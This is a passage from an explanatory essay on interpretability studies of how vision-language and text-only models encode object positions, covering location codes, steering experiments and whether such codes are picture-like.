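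The plot is weaker evidence of a map than it looks. In the formula for *h*, the codes from the four columns have weights in the proportions −3, −1, 1 and 3. Sixteen unrelated vectors of similar length in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so projecting them onto *h* would give values in those same proportions, and the plot would show a perfect grid. The share of the variation along the two directions is more informative. It would be about 2/15, or 13%, for unrelated vectors, but Kang and colleagues report around half or more in their checks of the method, so cells in the same part of the image do have related codes. In some models the two directions were highly correlated, which suggests that these models do not fully separate horizontal from vertical position.

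Averaging also makes it unclear whether the codes contain distances or only left-right order. The images cover every way of placing two objects in different cells. Suppose a word's code recorded only whether its object was to the left of the other one (−1), to the right (+1) or in the same column (0). Averaged over the other object's fifteen possible cells, the values for the four columns would be −0.8, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.8. These are evenly spaced, even though every single image produced −1, 0 or 1. Researchers could test for distance by keeping the cat still and moving the dog further away on the same side, which wouldn't change a code for order alone.

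### A derivation from position embeddings

Kang and colleagues offer a simple account of how the codes arise. An attention head adds to the word "dog" a weighted sum of the image tokens. Suppose that nearly all the weight goes to the patch *p*\* that shows the dog, and that each image token is a sum of content and position, $x_p=s_p+P\psi(p)$, where ψ(*p*) is the position embedding and *P* a fixed matrix. Subtracting the average over locations cancels the content, which leaves

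$$\Delta(p^*)\approx M\Big(\psi(p^*)-\frac1{16}\sum_p\psi(p)\Big),\qquad M=W_{\text{out}}W_VP$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the head's matrices. *M* is the same for every object, so the word receives a linearly transformed copy of the position embedding. If the output weights for "left" and "right" differ along the horizontal part of this copy, the model can answer from it directly.

A linear map restricted to three dimensions explained 85% of the variance in the codes in LLaVA-1.5, 87% in Llama 3.2 Vision and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. With two dimensions, it explained only 46% to 61%, so a flat map with a horizontal and a vertical axis misses much of the variance. Kang and colleagues suggest that the third dimension is distance from the centre. All these percentages are somewhat inflated, because the maps were scored on the same data used to fit them.

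Cui, Yang and colleagues found that mirroring the vision encoder's column numbers reversed most left–right answers, which is causal evidence for the first link in this chain. But such codes don't always need a position embedding. Kang and colleagues found similar codes for time in two video models that receive timing information as text.

### Steering with location codes

If the model uses the codes, editing them should change its answers. Kang and colleagues added one cell's code to the word for an object and subtracted the code for the mirrored cell. With columns numbered from 0 to 3, the edit is

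$$x\;\leftarrow\;x+\Delta(i,j)-\Delta(i,3-j)$$

On COCO-spatial, a set of photographs with labelled spatial relations, a median of about 64% of answers across 11 models switched to the opposite relation, compared with 29.5% when random vectors of the same length were used.

The figure for random vectors is high because the edits are large. Kang and colleagues scaled each code to five times the length of the word's own vector. They say the subtraction limits the length, but codes for opposite columns point in opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other makes the horizontal change bigger. They also took the results from the three layers where steering worked best.

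 The gap of about 35 points between codes and noise is still good evidence that the codes matter, but 64% is a favourable estimate.

The same edits also affected answers to other kinds of question. Steering one object away from another made "far" more likely and "near" less likely, and steering an object between two others made "in between" more likely. These changes would be hard to explain if a word carried only the label "left" or "right", so they are some evidence that the codes contain graded positions.

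Location also seems to link an object to its colour. Kang and colleagues used pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. Swapping the activations of the colour words in the middle layers changed the model's answer. In a worked example, swapping the activations of the object word, "backpack", did not. Kang and colleagues infer that a colour word acquires the code for the place where that colour appears, and that the model matches the colour to the object with the same code.

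The codes handle depth poorly. In LLaVA-1.5, the edits that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely and "behind" less likely, as if height and depth shared an axis. Cui, Yang and colleagues found a related dependence in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which tends to judge objects higher in the image to be farther away. Mirroring the encoder's row numbers changed 44% of the model's answers about depth, while mirroring the column numbers changed 20%. Randomly shuffling the row numbers pushed the answers in the same direction as mirroring them. The model therefore depends on intact row numbers for this cue, but the result doesn't show that it used the mirrored ones.

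Kang and colleagues tested only simple questions, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Ordinal codes at the last token

Cui, Prakash and colleagues showed a model images of three coloured squares in a row or column and had it complete sentences such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". They then replaced the activations at the last token with those from a second run, in which the squares had other colours and the sentence referred to the opposite direction.

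Suppose the correct answer in the first run is red, the colour of the leftmost square, and the third square, on the right, is blue. In the second run, the correct answer is black, the colour of the square on the right. The researchers replaced the last token's representation in the first run with the one from the second. When they did this in any of the first 20 layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed red. In layers 20 to 22 it became blue, and from layer 23 it became black. In the middle phase, the last token must therefore have carried something like "the third square", because blue is the colour of the third square in the first image but is not the answer to either run. The model looks up the colour afterwards. All five models in the study showed the same three phases, at different depths.

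This is an ordinal code, which gives an item's place in an order but not its identity or its distance from the other items.

### Strips of position information in the background

To find the source of this order, Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained linear probes on the image tokens that enter the language model. The probes learned to identify a square as left, middle or right from its own tokens, and were almost perfect on new images. When applied to background tokens, they gave the same label to tokens above and below a square, so their predictions formed vertical strips.

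In Gemma 3, the strips were already present at the input to the encoder, before any token had received information from another. A background token at that stage can encode only its own column, so the strips do not show that the background records where the squares are. Qwen2-VL adds no position vectors to its tokens, and there the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

The tokens later come to encode relative position as well as column number. Cui, Prakash and colleagues used two layouts, shifted so that the rightmost square in the first occupied the same place as the leftmost square in the second. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell these two squares apart, which it couldn't do from absolute position. A probe trained on one layout mostly failed on the other, so the tokens carry absolute position too.

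The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. They replaced the left and right squares' tokens with tokens from another image, so that each place kept its colour but received position information from the opposite side. Replacing only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but replacing the whole strips did, even at the input to the language model.

The two edits differ in size. In Qwen2-VL-7B, each square covers 4 of the 144 image tokens. A strip is four tokens wide, so if it runs the full height of the image, it contains 48 tokens, and two strips cover two thirds of the image. Part of the advantage may come from replacing more tokens. Replacing an equal number of tokens that cut across the strips would help separate the two explanations.

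Removing the position information from the image tokens lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the squares from 100% to 60%, where chance is 33%, so the language model evidently rebuilt some of the order. In this condition, exchanging only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. Cui, Prakash and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of position information and the language model is a backup, except in Pixtral. Salazar and colleagues found that blocking one route can make a model use another that it normally doesn't, so the backup may contribute little when the image tokens are intact.

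### Correcting errors in photographs

Cui, Prakash and colleagues also added the probes' directions, scaled by a strength α, to every image token of COCO-spatial photographs to amplify position information. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma 3's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions.

Those figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best α for each question after seeing which value worked. With a single α, the rates were 42.6% and 26.8%. When they chose α on some of the errors and tested it on the rest, it corrected 18 of 52 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 15 of 62 for Gemma 3, while random directions corrected 9 and 7. The effect is real but about half to two thirds the size of the headline figures.

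It is also unclear why the method works. It adds the same vector to every token, so the vector can't provide information about where anything is. It might make the existing position information have more influence in later layers. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected vertical errors almost as often as directions learned from vertical ones (33% and 35%). Cui, Prakash and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared code for order, but it is also consistent with a more general effect on how the model handles spatial questions.

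### Binding the objects to their roles

Two location codes aren't enough to answer the question about the dog and the cat. "Is the cat to the left or right of the dog?" involves the same two positions and has the opposite answer. If $c$ is the code on each object's word, the model needs the sign of

$$m=(c_{\text{target}}-c_{\text{reference}})\cdot h$$

where the target is the object whose position the question asks about. A positive *m* means "right".

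In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested both halves of this calculation by swapping either the objects' positions or their roles in the question. Models often answer one question in a pair correctly and the other incorrectly. On What'sUp, one version of LLaVA-1.6 answered 89% of single questions correctly, but answered both questions correctly in only 81% of pairs with swapped roles and 78% of pairs with swapped positions.

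Swapping activations in three models showed the expected sequence. When the objects had exchanged places, swaps had an effect at the image tokens in early layers, at the object words in middle layers and at the last token in late layers. Changing the image tokens also changed the location codes on the object words, which connects the two sites that Kang's and Cui's groups had studied separately. When only the roles had changed, swapping the image tokens necessarily had no effect, because they come before the question and can't depend on it.

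Song and colleagues then estimated a role direction, the average difference between the representations of an object's word when the object is the target and when it is the reference. They used two phrasings with opposite word orders so that the direction wouldn't just reflect which object came first. Reversing the direction on the two words weakened the correct answer more than random edits of the same magnitude. Strengthening it raised the share of role-reversed pairs that the models got right on What'sUp by 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and input.

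Roles matter for the question of format because a photograph doesn't contain them. Nothing in a picture of a dog beside a cat makes the dog the target. In the sentence "the dog is left of the cat", word order marks the dog as the target, and the model marks roles with a component alongside the location code on each word.

### Disagreements among the three studies

Kang and colleagues place the crucial information on object words, while Cui, Prakash and colleagues place it mainly on image tokens. Much of this difference arises because the information starts in the image tokens and later moves to the object words. The findings also differ on timing. Kang and colleagues found that image tokens stop mattering after the middle layers, whereas in Qwen2-VL-7B exchanging strips changed the answer until about layer 24 of 28. Differences between the tasks probably explain this. "The square to the left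 of the green square" doesn't name the target, so no word in the question can carry its code, and the model has to use the image again to find the colour.

The studies disagree more substantially about the role of the background. In Kang's derivation, the word "dog" gets its position from the dog's own patch. In Song and colleagues' experiments, replacing all the image tokens reversed between 51% and 69% of answers, averaged over layers, but replacing the objects' tokens and strips reversed only 5% to 34%. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) likewise found that removing an object's tokens spoils precise localisation but leaves answers about relations mostly intact until the removal extends to the surrounding context. Kang's derivation may describe one contribution to the code, but these results make it unlikely to be the only one.

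It is also unclear whether the codes give coordinates or only order. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues removed the encoder's position information and used the shifted layouts, the language model built a code that was almost entirely relative. Kang's evenly spaced grid is compatible with a relative code, for the reason given above, but order alone does not easily explain the results for "near" and "far".

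### Models that see only text

A text-only language model is a useful control because none of its codes can be left over from an image. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model short texts that described where everyday objects were relative to one another, such as a cup above a table and a book to its left. Linear probes identified the spatial relations almost perfectly.

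The vectors for spatial relations combine less neatly than the paper's title suggests. If relations combine like arrows on a map, the vector for "above and right" should point the same way as the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". In the model's full activation space, the average angle between the two was 67 degrees, not far from the 90 degrees expected of unrelated vectors. It fell to 6 degrees only after the researchers reduced the vectors to the three dimensions in which the relations varied most. The activations therefore contain a map-like structure, but it accounts for a small part of them.

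Adding these directions to the activations changed the model's answer to the intended relation in 74.3% of trials. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, had the lowest rate.

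Song and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving vision-language models the same scenes as images and as descriptions, and giving the corresponding text-only models just the descriptions. They swapped the location codes of the two object words and measured how often this reversed the answer at the best layer.

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
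| Description, same model | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, text-only language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Language models can thus build location codes from sentences and use them. This removes one reason for calling the codes depictive, namely that they come from a picture. It doesn't prove that they are descriptive, since a person can form a mental picture from a description. Researchers could also try using codes estimated from images to steer answers about descriptions. If these work as well as codes estimated from text, the code on the word has probably lost whatever was specific to the image.

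### Whether a grid of codes is a picture

There is a reasonable case for calling the codes iconic. Block's criterion is that iconic representations change by degrees along with what they represent, and the codes appear to do this. One could treat the words "dog" and "cat" as parts of a small map, with the difference between their codes as the distance between them. If the codes contain real distances, two animals that are close together in the image will have similar codes, and the results for "near" and "far" suggest that the model uses this similarity.

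But the grid in Kang's plot combines codes from thousands of images. For any one image and question, the model has one code for the dog and one for the cat, and nothing that represents the floor between them or an empty corner of the room. The dog's code has no part that represents its tail, and it changes little with the dog's size. These codes have the same format as the object list in the earlier example, with graded activations instead of numerals.

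A location code belongs to an object and varies with where the object is, whereas each part of a picture stands for a place and varies with what is there.

The location codes on object words are therefore not depictive, because they fail the checklist's parts and coverage conditions. No part of the representation is assigned to a region, and the number of codes depends on how many objects the question names. Steering shows that the model uses the codes, but this doesn't make them parts of a map. Clear evidence of graded distance wouldn't make them depictive either, since a pair of coordinates can have that too.

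The image tokens are a harder case because they do have a part for every region, including the empty ones, but the strip experiment suggests that the model uses the position information inside a token rather than the token's slot. In an ordinary picture, moving a piece moves what it shows. A map cut into squares, each printed with its grid reference, can still serve as a map when the squares are out of order, if its user puts them together by their references. The distance and use conditions distinguish a model that does something similar from one that merely copies the references of the objects it has to compare. One test would be to ask the model whether there is a gap between the dog and the cat, then alter the position information only in the empty tokens between them. If the answer changes as predicted while the two animals' own codes stay the same, the model is using the space between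 them as well as their coordinates.
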